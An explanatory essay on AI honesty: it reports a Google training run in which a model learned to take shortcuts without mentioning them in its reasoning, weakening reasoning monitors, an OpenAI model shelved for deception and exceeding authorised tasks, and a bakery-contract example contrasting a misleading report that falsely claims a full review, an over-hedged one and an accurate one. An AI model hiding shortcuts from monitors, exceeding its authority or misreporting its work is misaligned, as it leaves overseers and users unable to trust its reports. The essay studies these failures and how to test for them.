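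A company might also try to train honesty into a model's written reasoning, but an accident at Google shows how this can go wrong. In its October report, Google described a training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, an apparent improvement, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

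The training had partly taught the model to stop writing about shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Under this policy, the company must leave some visibly bad reasoning uncorrected, but the reasoning remains more useful as evidence of what the model is doing.

This also affects how much to trust OpenAI's figures for ordinary ChatGPT use, which came from a monitor that read the models' reasoning. If training had taught a model to keep deception out of its reasoning, the monitor would have reported less deception even if the model had not become more honest. Nothing suggests this happened with GPT-5, but a company that publishes such a figure should say whether training put any pressure on the reasoning.

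### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Honesty standards can affect whether a company releases a model. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

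OpenAI gave up a flagship release in a very competitive market, which is better evidence that its standards matter than any sentence in the Model Spec. That decision is weaker evidence about honesty in particular, because a model that exceeds its authority might be unfit for release even if it reports everything it does. Outsiders also can't tell how much deception OpenAI would have accepted. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to developers in November. If OpenAI published both models' results on the same tests, users could see what had improved.

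### A contract with unreadable pages

Suppose the owner of a small bakery is about to sign a 120-page supply contract. She uploads it to an assistant and asks whether the supplier can raise its prices or end the contract early. Pages 71 to 88 are scans too faint for the assistant to read. It reads the other 102 pages and finds two relevant clauses.

A misleading report might look like this:

> I've reviewed the full contract. The supplier can raise prices once a year, by no more than inflation (clause 14.2), and can end the contract early only if you miss two payments (clause 22.1). There are no other terms of this kind.

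The assistant described both clauses correctly, so a grader who looked them up might give the report full marks. But the assistant didn't review the full contract and has no basis for the report's last sentence. The report misrepresents how the assistant worked, implies that it could read the scans, and will lead the owner to expect no surprises.

An over-hedged report would avoid these false claims:

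> I'm an AI and can make mistakes. Contracts are complicated, and I may have missed something important. Clauses 14.2 and 22.1 might be relevant, but I'd suggest asking a qualified lawyer to review the whole document.

Every sentence is true, but the owner still can't tell that the assistant didn't read 18 pages but read the rest without difficulty. If she takes the advice, she will pay a lawyer to read all 120 pages. If she has seen the same warning on every other answer, she will probably ignore it and sign.

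An accurate report would be longer than either:

> I read pages 1–70 and 89–120. I couldn't read pages 71–88, which are faint scans. The contents page lists them as Schedule 3, "Charges". In the pages I read, I found two relevant terms. Clause 14.2 (page 31) lets the supplier raise prices once a year, by no more than inflation. Clause 22.1 (page 47) lets the supplier end the contract if you miss two payments. However, under clause 14.5 (page 32), Schedule 3 overrides clause 14, so the limit on price rises may not apply. Could you send a clearer copy of pages 71–88 before you sign?

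This report expresses confidence about the clauses and uncertainty only about what depends on the missing pages. It also gives the owner a next step. OpenAI's 2025 edition similarly recommends that, when glare obscures a printed page, the model mention the glare and ask the user to move the page or read it aloud.

The owner can check most of the report in a few minutes by looking up the three clauses on the pages it gives and opening page 71 to see whether the scan is faint. The misleading report cites two clauses, but she would have to read the whole contract to check its claim that there are no others, which is what she wanted to avoid.

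She can't easily check that the assistant read the 102 pages properly. A log could show that the text reached the model, but not that the model used it. The page numbers in the report don't prove it either, because the assistant could have found them just by searching for "price" and "terminate".

The assistant's developer could test this with 50 contracts that each have some unreadable pages. It would make two copies of each contract and add a clause to both letting the supplier "withdraw from this arrangement" at a month's notice. The clause would be on a readable page in the first copy and an unreadable page in the second. An assistant that reads what it says it reads should report the clause in the first copy and list the page as unreadable in the second. An assistant that only searches for "terminate" would miss the clause in both, however carefully it worded its report.
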